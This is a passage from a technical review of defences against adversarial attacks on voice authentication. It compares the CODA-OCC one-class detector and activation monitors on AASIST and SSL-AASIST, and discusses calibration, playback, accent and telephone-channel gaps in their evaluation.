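The simplest version fits a sphere around genuine speech. A network converts each genuine recording into a point $z_i$ in a space with many dimensions, and training looks for a centre $c$ and a radius $R$ that minimise

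$$R^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\; \|z_i - c\|^2 - R^2\big)$$

The first term keeps the sphere small, and the second penalises recordings that lie outside it. With $R = 1$, a recording at a distance of 0.8 from the centre adds nothing to the sum, while one at 1.2 adds $1.44 - 1 = 0.44$. The inconsistency score of a new recording is its distance from the centre.

In principle, the detector flags whatever lies outside the sphere. But as the formula is printed, enlarging the sphere never lowers the formula's value, because raising $R^2$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the first term and subtracts at most 0.1 from the second. The radius is therefore a poor threshold, and the experiments used one from a validation set instead.

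The next version uses several layers of wav2vec 2.0. The early layers mostly represent the sound itself, later ones represent speech sounds and then word meaning, and the last ones represent sound again. A single sphere for all the layers can obscure these differences, so the detector trains a separate sphere for each. It pulls each layer's points towards that layer's centre and towards a shared centre for genuine speech, and pushes the centres of different layers apart.

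The last addition deals with differences between kinds of genuine speech. Audiobooks from Libri-Light contain steady reading with little noise, while VoxCeleb2, taken from YouTube, has background noise and sometimes several speakers. CODA-OCC fits one sphere to each collection, with centres $c_S$ and $c_T$, and adds two terms to the quantity it minimises:

$$\|c_S - c_T\|^2 + \mathrm{MMD}(h_S, h_T)$$

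The first term draws the two centres together. The second, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how differently the features $h_S$ and $h_T$ from the two collections are distributed. With these terms, the network learns to ignore the differences between an audiobook and a YouTube interview, ideally while keeping the features that distinguish both from an attack.

### What each part contributes

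Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested every version on about 547,000 attacked and 124,000 genuine recordings:

| Detector | EER | AUC | False alarms, audiobooks | False alarms, YouTube | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sphere | 37.4% | 0.67 | 8.0% | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| Separate spheres for layers | 18.1% | 0.88 | 2.9% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| Alignment of the two collections | 13.5% | 0.93 | 5.0% | 20.9% | 14.0% |
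| Both (CODA-OCC) | 11.2% | 0.95 | 2.6% | 19.9% | 11.2% |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 19.8% | 0.90 | 5.2% | 17.3% | 30.0% |

The first row shows how badly a change in recording conditions can affect a detector. The single sphere, trained only on audiobooks, flagged a larger share of genuine YouTube recordings (65.7%) than of attacks (61.9%). Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more attacks.

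The single sphere still had an EER of 30.7% when it learned from both collections without alignment, so more varied training speech was not enough. Aligning only the features lowered the EER to 16.7%, aligning only the spheres lowered it to 18.9%, and aligning both lowered it to 13.5%.

The aligned versions had trained on YouTube speech from VoxCeleb2, though from different speakers than those in the test. Their false alarm rates in that test therefore don't show how they would perform on an unfamiliar kind of recording. The 33.2% false alarm rate for separate spheres, which had trained only on audiobooks, is a better guide to that. Even on familiar YouTube speech, CODA-OCC raised more false alarms than the vocoder detector.

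CODA-OCC is also not fully attack-independent. It trains only on genuine speech, but Wang and colleagues chose the final model by its EER on the validation set and took the threshold from the same set. The paper lists only genuine recordings in that set, but computing an EER requires attacks, so the set must have included some.

A more serious problem is that the test, like *FraudWhistler*'s playback test, contains no genuine speech played through a loudspeaker. If the attacked test recordings have the same mix as the whole collection, a detector that responded only to playback would flag 93% of them and none of the genuine ones, which would beat CODA-OCC. If CODA-OCC is itself responding to playback, its result is weak evidence that it can detect adversarial perturbations, though a bank might still welcome it, since customers rarely hold a loudspeaker to the phone. The detection rate for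 the unplayed attack files could show whether it is, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

Taken at face value, an EER of 11.2% is still far too high for routine use. In the earlier example of a bank with 100 attacks among 100,000 trials, CODA-OCC would catch about 89 attackers and turn away about 11,300 rightful users. Only one in 128 flagged trials would be an attack. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that the method is ready to help real-world deployment, unless a flag leads to a mild response, such as an extra security question.

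### Choosing the genuine speech for comparison

How well a detector appears to perform can depend entirely on the genuine recordings in its test. Gavin_Lee (2026), in *Watching the Wrong Thing*, showed this with two systems that distinguish human from synthetic speech. AASIST is a small network with about 298,000 parameters. SSL-AASIST has a similar final part but takes its input from a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0 with about 300 million parameters.

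Gavin_Lee attacked both networks with white-box PGD and fitted monitors to the activity at many points inside each. A monitor measures how far a recording's activity is from the usual values, relative to how much these normally vary. The attacked recordings were compared first with untouched recordings and then with harmlessly processed ones. About 87% of the 13,685 processed recordings had added random noise with the same energy as the attack, and the rest were MP3-compressed or resampled.

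| | AASIST monitor | SSL-AASIST monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AUC against untouched recordings | 0.987 | 0.823 |
| AUC against processed recordings | 0.851 | 0.920 |
| False alarms on processed recordings, threshold from untouched ones | 73% | 2.5% |

The AASIST monitor is clearly better in the first row and clearly worse in the other two. Most published AUCs are measured under conditions like those in the first row, but an operator whose callers use compressed audio needs results for the other two.

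The 73% is partly due to calibration. A defender can raise the threshold until only 5% of processed recordings exceed it, but the AASIST monitor then misses many of the attacks it was meant to catch. It detects about 61% of them when the threshold is set using MP3 recordings and 55% when it is set using noisy ones.

In SSL-AASIST, all 24 layers of the wav2vec 2.0 part flagged every processed recording when the threshold was set on untouched speech. The useful monitor was much later in the network. CODA-OCC takes its features from the same family of models, which strengthens the suspicion that it responds to playback itself. Its training on two collections should make it less sensitive to harmless changes than these monitors were, but no one has tested it on processed or replayed genuine speech.

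Gavin_Lee also found that a weak monitor can hinder attackers. When the attack on AASIST also had to evade the monitor, the monitor's AUC dropped to 0.088, but the attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 13.0%. These results come from one person's project on two related networks, and a better-optimised attack might succeed more often.

When recording conditions change, moving the detector's threshold is sometimes enough. On a new speech collection, SSL-AASIST labelled 57.6% of genuine human speech as synthetic. With a new threshold, its overall error fell from 28.7% to 4.2%, because human speech still scored differently from synthetic speech. A new threshold reduced AASIST's error only from 37.4% to 28.9%, because many of its scores for human and synthetic speech now overlapped. These results are for detecting synthetic speech, but a detector of adversarial speech can also have a misplaced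 threshold or overlapping scores.

### Accents, languages and telephone calls

Background noise is the best-studied change in genuine speech, and it may be the least troublesome source of score variation. The LMD study had already matched the noise in genuine recordings to the attacks. When Chen and colleagues replaced the white noise with recorded noise, speech or music, the EERs of the vocoder and the nearly binary mask changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. That test used their largest BIM attacks, so it is weaker evidence about faint ones. Measurements inside a network can be more sensitive, as shown by the effect of a competing talker on local intrinsic dimension.

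There is much less evidence on accents. VoxCeleb includes speakers with many accents, but Chen and colleagues give only overall results, which can hide a high false alarm rate for one accent. If 5% of a bank's callers share an accent and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them and 0.5% of everyone else, the overall false alarm rate is still about 1%. The bank would notice the difference only if it measured that group separately.

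*DistriBlock* detected attacks on Italian, Mandarin, German and English recognisers. Each language had its own recogniser and calibration, so the results don't show whether a threshold learned in one language works in another. The vocoder trained on a different, multilingual collection caught noticeably fewer faint attacks on VoxCeleb1, but both the languages and the recording conditions had changed, so the drop can't be attributed to language alone.

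Telephone calls are the most important gap, because these papers often cite phone banking as their motivation. Wang and colleagues recorded with phones but did not send the sound through a call. Gavin_Lee's processed recordings came from studio speech and did not include the effects of a telephone codec, lost data packets, or real microphones and rooms. Gavin_Lee expects real calls to be harder.

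The high-frequency mask from the LMD study could fail on a traditional phone call because it deletes only frequencies that the call doesn't carry. The score would stay the same, and every attack would pass. The defender could repeat the search for a cutoff on telephone speech, but a lower cutoff also removes more of the voice.

An operator can also set separate thresholds for landlines, mobile phones and internet calls, but each threshold then needs its own calibration set.
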